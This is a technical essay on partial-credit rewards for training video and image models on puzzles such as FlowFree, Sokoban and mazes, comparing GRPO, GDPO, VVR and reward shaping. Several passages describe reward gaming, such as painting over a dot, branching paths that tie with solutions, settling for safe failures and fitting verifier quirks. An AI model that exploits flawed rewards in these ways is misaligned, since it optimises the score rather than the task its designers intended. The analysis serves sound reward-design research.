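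These weights can reward a rule violation. Suppose a board has four colours, the blue path is in two pieces, and the cell between them is the end dot of a finished green path. If the model paints that dot blue, the blue path is joined, which adds 0.0375 for validity and 0.075 for connected regions. The model loses 0.044 for overwriting the dot and 0.0375 for breaking the green path. The reward rises by about 0.03, although the board can't be completed unless the dot is restored. A correct solution would still score highest.

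The nominal weights can also be misleading, because a sub-score affects the advantages only if it varies within the group. If all 16 videos keep every dot, endpoint preservation adds 0.35 to every reward and to the mean, so it doesn't change the advantages. Endpoint preservation has the largest weight in the FlowFree reward, but it could have little influence once supervised training has taught the model to keep the dots. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much each sub-score varied.

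In Sokoban, half the reward is for boxes on targets and half is for valid transitions. An 81-frame video of a three-box puzzle might show all the boxes reaching their targets, but one sliding through a wall in a single transition. Another video of the same puzzle and length might show only legal moves, but with only two boxes reaching their targets. If all 80 transitions count, the illegal video earns 0.99 and the legal one 0.83. A product or a minimum would also score the illegal video higher, because one bad transition in 80 hardly lowers the transition score. A gate that counted the boxes only if every transition was legal would reverse the order, giving the illegal video 0.49 and the legal one 0.83.

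VideoRLVR trains on all three puzzles together, and a dispatcher picks the reward function for each prompt. The reward functions don't need a common scale because GRPO compares a maze video only with other videos of the same maze.

For Wan-R1, Liu and colleagues use weights of 0.3 for exact match, 0.5 for precision and 0.2 for fidelity. On a ten-step path in an unaltered maze, each consecutive correct step adds 0.05, except the last, which adds 0.35 because it also completes the exact match. The exact-match term thus acts as a bonus for finishing. (Their robot-navigation reward is also a weighted sum, with 0.5 for average frame similarity, 0.2 for the pace of change and 0.3 for the first and last frames.)

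Fidelity has much less influence on the reward when changes to the scene are small. The missing wall segment in the earlier example would lower the reward by 0.0005, a hundredth of what one correct step adds. Even the large drop in fidelity on Sokoban lowers it by only about 0.04. Over the same training, exact match rose from 4.2 to 30.6 percent and precision from 44.3 to 46.9 percent, which together add about 0.09. The model's total reward therefore rose even though it was altering the scene more. This doesn't prove that the weights caused the drop in fidelity, but they did little to discourage it.

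There isn't much evidence for these particular weights. Liu and colleagues describe them as robust but report no run with different values. In the closest comparison, on regular mazes, adding precision to a reward based on exact match alone raised the exact-match rate from 58.3 to 61.1 percent. The published percentages are all consistent with 72 test mazes, in which case the difference is two mazes.

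### VVR's sum with a penalty factor

VVR combines a sum with a product. For each group of requested objects, such as the three red circles, Li and colleagues first compute

$$r_i = 0.45\,r_{\text{count}} + 0.20\,r_{\text{shape}} + 0.20\,r_{\text{layout}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{size}}$$

They average this over the object groups. For a prompt that includes a relation, such as "left of", the weighted sum $S$ gives that average a weight of 0.55. The average relation score, $r_{\text{rel}}$, and the score for avoiding forbidden content, $r_{\text{forbid}}$, get 0.15 each. The absence of unmatched objects gets 0.10, and the background gets 0.05. If the prompt has no relation, the relation term is dropped and the sum of the other terms is divided by 0.85.

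The reward is $\psi S$, where $\psi$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues introduced it to stop the model from exploiting one easy requirement while ignoring the others. It multiplies four numbers:

- for counts, $0.10 + 0.90\,r_{\text{count}}$, using the average count score;
- for relations, $0.25 + 0.75\,r_{\text{rel}}$, or 1 if the prompt has none;
- for unmatched objects, 1 minus their number divided by the number of objects requested, with a minimum of 0;
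- for forbidden content, the score $r_{\text{forbid}}$ itself.

Take the prompt for three red circles to the left of two blue squares, and assume that missing objects score 0 on every object property:

| Image | $S$ | $\psi$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct background, no objects | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| All objects correct, circles on the wrong side | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| As requested, but 18 pixels apart instead of 24 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
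| Everything correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum alone would give the empty image almost a third of the maximum, but the penalty removes nearly all of that. The penalty also avoids part of the problem with a plain product, since the count and relation factors never fall to 0. A model that puts the circles on the wrong side can still increase its reward by correcting the number of circles. The other two factors can reach 0, so an image with five stray shapes and five requested objects gets no reward.

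VVR also normalises rewards differently from VideoRLVR. It subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which has 32 prompts with 24 images each. A group whose rewards vary widely therefore gets larger advantages than one whose rewards are close together, so the penalty can affect how strongly a prompt influences training.

Li and colleagues used this reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, without a supervised stage. Training took 3,000 updates and about 2.3 million generated images. On VVRBench, their benchmark of 10,000 prompts, the share of images that met every requirement rose from 2.8 to 28.3 percent. FLUX.2-dev, the strongest open-weight model they tested without such training, reached 19.2 percent.

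The training prompts for this run were easy. Each added only one type of requirement to the objects' colours, shapes and counts, and none exceeded 20 on a complexity score that rises with the number of requirements and objects. Success still rose on harder prompts, by 17.2 percentage points at complexity 21–26, 8.3 points at 26–31 and 1.4 points at 31–48. The untrained model had solved almost none of these. A second run, on prompts matching the benchmark's range of difficulty, reached 46.6 percent success overall and 21.8 percent in the hardest range.

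Single requirements also improved faster than whole images in the two runs. On prompts harder than its training set, the easy run closed 79 percent of the gap between the untrained model and the second run when counts were scored with partial credit, but only 55 percent when every count in an image had to be right. For relations, the figures were 64 and 46 percent.

VVRBench uses the same verifier as the training reward, so some of the gain could come from fitting the verifier's quirks, but results on other tests suggest that this doesn't explain all of it. The easy run improved eight of ten other measures, including GenEval, a test of counts, colours and positions with everyday objects (from 0.616 to 0.729), and a test of rendering text in images (from 0.476 to 0.587). Annotators also preferred its images to the untrained model's on 160 ordinary prompts, with a win rate of 71.6 percent.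 The other two measures, an aesthetic score and one of the human-preference scores, fell slightly. In one example, the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading.

Li and colleagues then mixed VVR with other training objectives. They scored each prompt with its own reward instead of adding the rewards together, and the mix determined how many prompts came from each source. Adding the easy VVR prompts to training on GenEval2, a newer test with real objects, improved all ten measures outside VVR. Adding them to text-rendering training lowered the text score from 0.962 to 0.941, probably because the model saw only half as many text prompts.

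The results show that the combined reward works. None of the nine training runs used VVR's exact pass-or-fail verdict or the weighted sum without the penalty as the reward, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from partial credit or from the penalty.

### Normalising each sub-score before adding

When GRPO adds the sub-scores before normalising, outputs with different sub-scores can get the same advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, using the sample standard deviation. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now meets both requirements instead of one.

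*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) shows that graded scores have a related problem. If the competing outputs are held fixed, an output's advantage in GRPO depends only on its total score, so a caption that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.3 and 0.9.

The remedy in GDPO is to normalise each reward within the group and then add the results. For reward $k$ and output $j$,

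$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

The last step normalises $A^{(j)}$ across the whole batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, answers with totals of 0 and 1 get −0.71 and +0.71 as before, and those with totals of 0 and 2 get −1.41 and +1.41.

For any one group, this amounts to a weighted sum in which each weight is divided by its sub-score's standard deviation. Here is how that works for four outputs and two equally weighted properties, using the standard deviation from the earlier tables and leaving out the batch step:

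| Output | Property 1 | Property 2 | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO gives A more credit because its property is rarer in the group. But it doesn't distinguish every combination of scores. In one of the paper's examples, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three zero advantage because the two normalised scores cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues say the advantages would be non-zero. With unequal weights, both GDPO and ordinary GRPO give non-zero advantages.

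Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies small differences. If A's score on property 1 drops from 1 to 0.1 while the others stay at 0, its GDPO advantage is still +0.73. A then ranks above B and C, even though its total is 0.1 and theirs is 1. Ordinary GRPO would give A an advantage of −0.89. If the 0.1 came from a misread pixel, GDPO would turn an almost harmless parser error into a strong training signal. This is a particular risk for sub-scores that hardly vary, such as endpoint preservation in a model that has learned to keep the dots.

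It also means the designer no longer sets a fixed trade-off between properties, since the effective weights change from group to group. A complete solution still gets the highest advantage, because no other output can beat it on any sub-score. Without the batch step, some GDPO runs failed to converge.

### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a language model has to call software functions in a fixed format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the reward for the correctness of the calls ranged from −3 to 3. On a standard benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 percent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. Its format was correct 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. A model with 3 billion parameters showed smaller gains.

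Part of this advantage may come from GDPO putting the two rewards on the same scale. In a plain sum, correctness can change the total by six points and format by only one. Rescaling the correctness reward before using GRPO would test this, but the tool-calling results don't include such a run.

The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and keeping responses to at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had higher accuracy in ten of the fifteen comparisons, GRPO in four, and one was a tie. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. In the coding experiments with three rewards (tests passed, length and freedom from bugs), the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long.

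The mathematics runs also directly compare weights with gates. Keeping a response short is easier than solving a hard problem, and models trained with either method learned to do it first, which reduced correctness. For a model with 7 billion parameters, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Overlong responses on AIME, a set of competition problems, clearly increased only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

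Rewarding short responses only if the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the original model's 55.4 percent. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for the original model. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, still below the original model, and the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1 to 29.2 percent.

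## What partial credit gives the model when success is rare

Under an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns only from groups with at least one success and at least one failure. The chance of getting such a group depends on the policy's success rate and the group size.

### How often a group contains both outcomes

Suppose the policy solves a puzzle with probability $p$, and training samples $G$ independent outputs for it. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is whatever remains:

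$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Here are the values for VideoRLVR's supervised checkpoint, if every puzzle of a type were equally hard:

| Puzzle | Success rate before reinforcement learning | Mixed groups, $G=4$ | Mixed groups, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 79.6% | 99.9% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.2% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | 11.1% | 37.6% |

With groups of 16 videos, the policy can learn from almost every maze group but only about a third of the FlowFree groups. Larger groups would help, but getting both successes and failures in 90 percent of the FlowFree groups would take 95 videos per board, which requires about six times as much compute to generate.

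*PATS* (2026) shows that the formula peaks at a success rate of one half. *DRIFT* (2026) treats rates between 0.2 and 0.8 as the range in which GRPO reliably has a signal. Success rates on FlowFree and Sokoban start far below that range.

The real shares are probably lower than those in the table because puzzles differ in difficulty. The formula is concave in $p$, so averaging it over easy and hard puzzles gives a smaller result than applying it to the average success rate. If the model solves a quarter of the FlowFree boards 9.6 percent of the time and never solves the others, its average success rate is still 2.4 percent, but only 20 percent of groups are mixed. If it solves 4 percent of the boards 60 percent of the time and never solves the rest, the share drops to 4 percent. The 32 percent for FlowFree is therefore an upper limit at that success rate. The Maze figure is also an upper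 limit. If the model solved half the mazes 95 percent of the time and the other half 37 percent of the time, about 78 percent of groups would be mixed.

Uniform groups are also common in training on text. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports on 800 groups of four answers from a run that trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems. In 69 percent of the groups, all four answers earned the same reward. The paper proposes comparing each reward with a fixed threshold instead of the group mean. A group of failures then produces an update, but it pushes equally against every answer, including the one that came closest to being correct.

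The policy may still learn little from a mixed group. At a success rate of 2.4 percent, 83 percent of the mixed groups of 16 contain exactly one success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains why that makes the update noisy. Each output has a gradient, the direction in which the weights would move to make that output more likely. For an all-or-nothing reward, the GRPO update is proportional to the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures. With one success, the first average comes from a single video, so it also reflects features of that video unrelated to solving the puzzle. If successes and failures are equally variable, the difference between the averages has more than four times the variance it would have with eight successes and eight failures.

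### Learning from failed attempts

Partial credit helps because a model usually gets parts of a solution right more often than the whole. Suppose a model solving a six-colour FlowFree board draws each colour's path correctly 54 percent of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole board 2.5 percent of the time, since $0.54^6 \approx 0.025$. Most groups of 16 attempts contain no solved board, but for any one colour, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect paths is over 99.9 percent.

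If the reward counts correct paths, training can make each of them more likely even when no attempt solves the whole board. If paths were independent, raising the success rate for each from 54 to 65.5 percent would roughly triple the success rate for the whole board, to 7.9 percent. Real paths aren't independent, because they compete for the same cells and a path that joins its own dots may block another colour. The argument works only to the extent that getting one part right doesn't make the others harder.

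### Low reward variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study a more general version of the problem. They look at language models trained with learned reward models, where a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Accuracy here means the share of output pairs that the reward ranks in the right order. It ignores how far apart the scores are, which *reward variance* measures:

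$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r])^2\big]$$

Both averages are over the current policy's outputs for one prompt. An all-or-nothing reward with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.224 at Maze's starting success rate and 0.023 at FlowFree's.

Let $V$ be the initial policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum ten times as long. The bound holds because the gradient of the training objective is close to zero when the policy's likely outputs all earn nearly the same reward. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. This is true even if the reward ranks every pair of outputs correctly, because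 their scores can still be almost identical.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a separate reward model standing in for true human preferences. They trained the policy with five learned rewards of varying accuracy, and with a reward that kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores. After one pass over the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The compressed reward was perfectly accurate but produced slower progress than less accurate ones. The correlations are rough because there were so few rewards. The advantage of high variance also doesn't last indefinitely, since in longer runs with an inaccurate reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

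This theory explains how the all-or-nothing verdict can be a poor reward to train on even though it is perfectly accurate about success. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward depends on the starting policy, so the same reward can work well for a model that solves two thirds of its puzzles and badly for one that solves 2 percent.

The theory doesn't imply that partial credit always has higher variance, though. If FlowFree's graded rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance would be 0.01, less than half that of the all-or-nothing reward. The main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a small spread in rewards gave small updates. GRPO does divide by it, so the size of the spread matters less there than how many groups have any spread and whether it reflects progress on the task. The proof assumes exact gradients and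 a model that picks tokens from a list, so it applies to video models only by analogy.

### The all-or-nothing run in VideoRLVR

Zhu and colleagues tested the all-or-nothing reward on two of their three puzzles. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test puzzles of each type.

| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 5 passes (starting point) | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
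| Supervised, 10 passes | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing, 1,000 steps | 72.9% | 2.5% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, dense reward | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On FlowFree, the model trained with partial credit solved 79 boards, against 25 with the all-or-nothing reward. Sampling error in the test set is very unlikely to explain this gap. On Maze, the all-or-nothing reward led to seven more solved mazes in 1,000, which is well within sampling error. So partial credit helped where success was rare and made no measurable difference where it was common, as expected from the mixed-group formula.

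The FlowFree gain was large relative to the starting point, but the model still failed on 92 percent of boards. Its overlap with the stored solutions, measured by F1, rose only from 42.4 to 44.0. Training may have mostly fixed boards that were already nearly right, or the model may have found valid solutions other than the stored one.

For Sokoban, there is no all-or-nothing run to compare with. Zhu and colleagues say the sparse reward gives little useful signal there too, and the low starting success rate makes this plausible. But the rise from 2.9 to 6.1 percent shows only that reinforcement learning with the dense reward worked better than more supervised training, not how much of the gain came from partial credit.

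It's also unclear whether the two kinds of run had equal budgets. The dense run made one pass over 30,000 puzzles, while the all-or-nothing results cover 1,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of puzzles per step. One pass would take 1,000 steps at 30 puzzles per step but 3,750 at eight. They also don't say whether the all-or-nothing run trained on the puzzles jointly, as the dense run did.

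A longer all-or-nothing run would probably have improved the Maze result, since success was still rising by about 1.4 points every 200 steps when the measurements stopped. FlowFree showed no such trend, with all six measurements, including the starting point, between 2.3 and 2.6 percent. More steps might eventually have produced enough successes for learning to start, but there is no sign of that in the measurements. Plotting progress for both rewards against the number of generated videos would make the comparison much stronger.

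Zhu and colleagues attribute the flat FlowFree result to groups rarely containing a success. This may be right, but the starting success rate alone doesn't establish it. If all boards were equally hard, nearly a third of the groups would have been mixed, and we would expect some slow improvement. Either a small set of easy boards produced most of the successes, or the updates from groups with a single success were too noisy to produce much improvement. The paper doesn't report how many groups were mixed during training, which would help distinguish these explanations.

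The finished model also beat the other video models in the comparison. Veo 3.1, the best commercial video model on Maze, solved 26.0 percent. GPT-5.5 Pro, a language model that received the maze as text, solved 66.0 percent, about the same as the supervised checkpoint. On a separate test of unfamiliar visual reasoning tasks, VideoRLVR scored 60.2, against 26.2 for CogVideoX1.5, a model of similar size. The supervised checkpoint has no score on that test, so the difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, let alone to the dense reward.

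### Wan-R1: a small difference on regular mazes

In Wan-R1, Liu and colleagues trained on all five VR-Bench puzzle types. The table shows how often the videos matched the stored path exactly and how often the player reached the goal by any route.

| Puzzle | Exact match before | Exact match after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
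| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Exact match rose by 26 to 51 points on four of the five types, but how often the model reached the goal hardly changed on any of them. Training taught the model to follow the stored path more closely when it did reach the goal.

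Performance got worse on irregular mazes, which have curved corridors. Exact match fell by nine points, precision fell from 71.6 to 68.4 percent, and the successful routes became longer. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that the trained model improves on the supervised one across all maze types and metrics. Their results table lists gains over the untrained base model, so it shows a 47.9-point improvement on irregular mazes. With only about 72 test puzzles per type, the nine-point drop could be chance, but the improvement on regular mazes is too large to be explained that way.

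The reward ablation covers regular mazes only:

| Reward | Exact match | Success rate | Precision | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% | 10.3% |
| Exact match alone | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 4.4% |
| Exact match and precision | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 5.2% |

Rewarding exact match alone, which is all-or-nothing, produced 25.0 of the 27.8 points gained. Adding precision to the reward contributed only the other 2.8, while precision itself and path length got slightly worse. The paper says the exact-match reward gave "limited improvement" over supervised training, with negligible signal early on, but the numbers don't support this. The paper also describes runs that rewarded only reaching the goal, or only precision, but gives no figures for them.

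The mixed-group formula would predict a small difference here. With groups of eight and a starting exact-match rate of one third, 96 percent of groups would be mixed if the mazes were equally hard. For Sokoban, which started at 4.2 percent, the same calculation gives 29 percent. An ablation on Sokoban would therefore have been a much better test of partial credit.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from a simpler task, drawing a box around an object in a photograph. A graded reward was based on the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, measured from 0 to 1. An all-or-nothing reward was given only if the overlap exceeded 0.75. Both rewards led to boxes above that threshold for about 63 percent of images. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the graded reward reached about 39 percent and the all-or-nothing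 reward 24 percent. The extra detail in the graded reward helped above 0.75, where the all-or-nothing reward no longer distinguished between boxes.

### Why the model still needs a competent start

Partial credit can rank failed attempts only if some are closer to a solution than others. When Liu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and trained with the graded reward, exact match on regular mazes stayed at 0.0 percent. The success rate was 2.8 percent and precision was 4.0 percent, both lower than the untrained model's 6.9 and 6.6 percent.

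The reward's weights may explain this. With the published weights, the untrained model's average precision adds only 0.03 points to the reward, while its fidelity score of 85.5 percent adds 0.17. The videos in a group would still have had different rewards, but many of those differences may have come from how well each video preserved the background, which would have left GRPO with little signal about the route.

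A model may be able to learn from partial credit even when its exact-match rate is zero. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the model supervised training on easy mazes only. It matched the stored path on none of the easy regular mazes, but its precision was 40.1 percent, meaning that it got well into the route before making a mistake. After GRPO on easy mazes, exact match on them was 87.5 percent. It is unclear whether partial credit led to this success, because the experiment has no all-or-nothing comparison and the model's starting point is uncertain. Exact match after training, averaged over the three difficulty levels, is 61.1 percent, identical to the main result. Both figures may come from the same trained model, in which case it may have started from the stronger checkpoint.

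VVR's image model started from a success rate of 2.8 percent and improved without a special supervised stage, so the competence doesn't have to come from one.

A more controlled experiment on the starting point comes from Ramasubramanian and colleagues, who used mazes written as text. They trained a small model on example routes and saved seven checkpoints, whose rates of finding a shortest path ranged from 0.012 to 0.83 percent. They then ran reinforcement learning from each one, with three random seeds and 16 attempts per maze. If $L^*$ is the shortest possible length, $L$ the length of the attempted path and $d$ the remaining distance to the goal, the reward was

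$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L^* - d}{L^*}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L^*}{L}\right)\mathbb{I}(\text{goal reached})$$

with each term limited to the range 0 to 1, and a reward of 0 for a path that hits a wall. With a shortest path of 32 moves, an attempt that stops eight moves short of the goal earns 0.375, while one that reaches it in 40 moves earns 0.9.

Even with this partial credit, GRPO didn't learn reliably from the weakest checkpoints. When the success rate started at 0.024 percent, it stayed near zero with up to 256 attempts per maze. At the standard 16 attempts, each training step sampled 4,096 paths, of which only about one would have been a shortest path. The policy's outputs lost most of their variety within a few hundred steps, and the paths stayed about the same length. GRPO did learn from the stronger checkpoints, although all of them started below 1 percent.

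TailRL, the method Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose, learned from weaker checkpoints using the same reward. It treats every reward level as a threshold and divides a fixed amount of credit among the attempts that reach it, so an attempt that reaches a level alone gets all of that level's credit. In a group with eight rewards of 0.1, seven of 0.4 and one of 0.6, GRPO gives the best attempt about 2.5 times the advantage of each attempt at 0.4, so the seven together outweigh it. TailRL gives the best attempt 33 times the advantage of each attempt at 0.4. GRPO therefore failed on these checkpoints partly because of how it weighted good attempts, and not only because they were rare. But TailRL still needed the policy to produce such attempts during training, and with four attempts per maze instead of 16, it stayed near zero too.

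## When partial credit changes which output is best

A model trained with partial credit learns to raise its average reward, which isn't the same as raising its success rate. In reinforcement learning, *potential-based reward shaping* is a well-known way to add a bonus without changing which behaviour is best. But it was developed for agents that act one step at a time, and it can't rank failed outputs when the reward arrives only once.

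### Bonuses that cancel out

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the end of a maze. To speed up learning, the designer adds a small bonus for every step that brings it closer. If steps away from the goal carry no penalty, the agent can walk back and forth and collect the bonus indefinitely. Ng, Harada and Russell described this problem in 1999, using the example of an agent that learns to ride a bicycle in circles.

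Their solution charges the agent for moving away. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state $s$ that says how promising it is. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here are three routes through a small grid with $\gamma = 1$. The potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, and it is 0 once the episode has ended, whether at the goal or in lava.

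| Steps left to the goal | Bonus at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, goal | +1, +1, +1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, goal | +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, lava | +1, +2 | 3 |

The totals agree because the sum telescopes. Over a route $s_0, \dots, s_T$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

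Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the last potential is 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The average reward of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this classical guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, explain that Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment.

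The guarantee covers the best policy but not how the agent behaves while it learns. In the table, the largest single bonus is for falling into the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in a 9×9 grid world with a line of lava that has one gap. A potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled lava deaths early in training. They also tested a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing moves away from the goal. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two cells could earn about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with that bonus learned the task.

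### One reward for the whole output

VideoRLVR gives each video a single reward, so only the total matters. A potential-based bonus with a final potential of 0 would add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to that total. All 16 attempts at a maze start from the same puzzle, so they would all get the same addition, and GRPO would remove it when it subtracts the group mean. A group of 16 failures would still have 16 advantages of zero. (Each video also starts from random noise. If the potential depended on that noise, the totals could differ, but the differences would have nothing to do with what the model drew.)

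*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also observes that, in tasks that reward only the goal, all finite attempts that miss the goal have the same return when the final potential is 0. The paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials.

With a non-zero final potential and $\gamma = 1$, an output's total reward is

$$\text{success} + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\Phi(s_T)$ can rank failures because, like a partial-credit score, it measures how good the finished output is. But it also breaks the guarantee. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this term biases the total return and can change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that this happens because an agent's actions affect where it ends up, and so affect the term too.

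When a designer gives one reward per output, partial credit that ranks failures changes the objective. This can do harm in two ways. A correct solution may no longer score highest, or it may still score highest while the model earns more on average by not attempting it.

### Keeping solutions at the top

Two conditions together keep solutions at the top. Each sub-property must be *necessary*, so that no output can be a solution without it. Then every solution gets full marks. The sub-properties must also be *jointly sufficient*, so that an output with all of them has to be a solution. Then nothing else gets full marks. If both conditions hold, a weighted sum, a product and a minimum all give solutions a score of 1 and everything else less. (The weights in the sum must be positive, and each sub-score must reach 1 only when its property holds.)

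It is easy to write a list of necessary properties that isn't sufficient. Take this 4×4 FlowFree board, with capital letters for the original dots:

```
Puzzle        A solution      Model's last frame
. . . .       b b b b         b b b b
B R . .       B R r b         B R r b
. . R B       g g R B         r r R B
G . . G       G g g G         G g g G
```

In the model's version, all the dots are in place, each colour forms one connected region that joins its two dots, and the board is full. Under the illustrative scoring rules used earlier, all four sub-scores are 1. But red isn't a valid path, because it has a branch that dead-ends at the left edge. The rules don't require each cell of a path to have exactly one neighbour of its own colour along the route if it is a dot, and exactly two otherwise. Whether VideoRLVR would reject this board depends on how its path-validity score works, which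 Zhu and colleagues don't specify.

Here the branching board ties with the solution for the highest score. GRPO then does not favour either one, and the policy may drift towards whichever is easier to generate.

Rewarding a property that a correct solution doesn't need can rank that solution below a failure. In Wan-R1, for example, Liu and colleagues reward matching the stored shortest path. Suppose a Trapfield video takes a valid ten-step route that differs from the stored one at the first step. Precision and exact match are both 0, so the video earns only the 0.2 for fidelity. Another video follows the stored route for nine steps and then walks into a trap. Its precision is 0.9, so it earns $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.65$. If both videos are in the same group, training favours the one that failed.

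Wan-R1 still reached the goal on every Trapfield test, because following the stored route to the end earns the full reward and also solves the puzzle. But the model has to unlearn other valid routes, which could hurt on a harder puzzle, where it may have few successes to begin with.

### Settling for a safe failure

Even when every solution scores 1 and everything else scores less, a model that can't solve the task reliably may earn more by not trying. Compare two strategies for the same puzzle:

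- The ambitious strategy solves it 20 percent of the time and scores 0.1 otherwise. Its mean reward is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$.
- The safe strategy never solves it but always scores 0.6.

Training on average partial-credit reward favours the safe strategy, even though it never succeeds. An all-or-nothing reward would favour the ambitious strategy, which would average 0.2 compared with 0 for the safe one.

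In general, let the ambitious strategy succeed with probability $p$ and score $f$ when it fails, and let the safe strategy always score $s$. The ambitious strategy has the higher mean if $p + (1-p)f > s$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, the threshold is $0.5/0.9$, or about 56 percent. If these scores applied to VideoRLVR's puzzles, the supervised checkpoint's success rate would be above the threshold on Maze (66.1 percent) and far below it on FlowFree (2.4 percent). The incentive to settle for partial credit is therefore strongest on tasks where success is rare, which are also the tasks where partial credit is most useful.

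The threshold also depends on how the ambitious strategy scores when it fails. If its failures score 0.55 instead of 0.1, the threshold drops to 11 percent, and if they score 0.6 or more, the cautious strategy never has the higher expected score. This may be why VideoRLVR's success rate on FlowFree rose despite starting so low. An attempt to solve the whole board that goes wrong in one place still fills most of the cells and joins most of the dots, so it scores little less than a cautious one.

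A designer can lower the threshold by paying a bonus $b$ for full success, on top of the usual 1. The condition becomes

$$p > \frac{s - f}{1 + b - f}$$

| Success bonus $b$ | Success rate at which ambition pays ($s = 0.6$, $f = 0.1$) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% |
| 1 | 26.3% |
| 2 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 8.5% |
| 20 | 2.4% |

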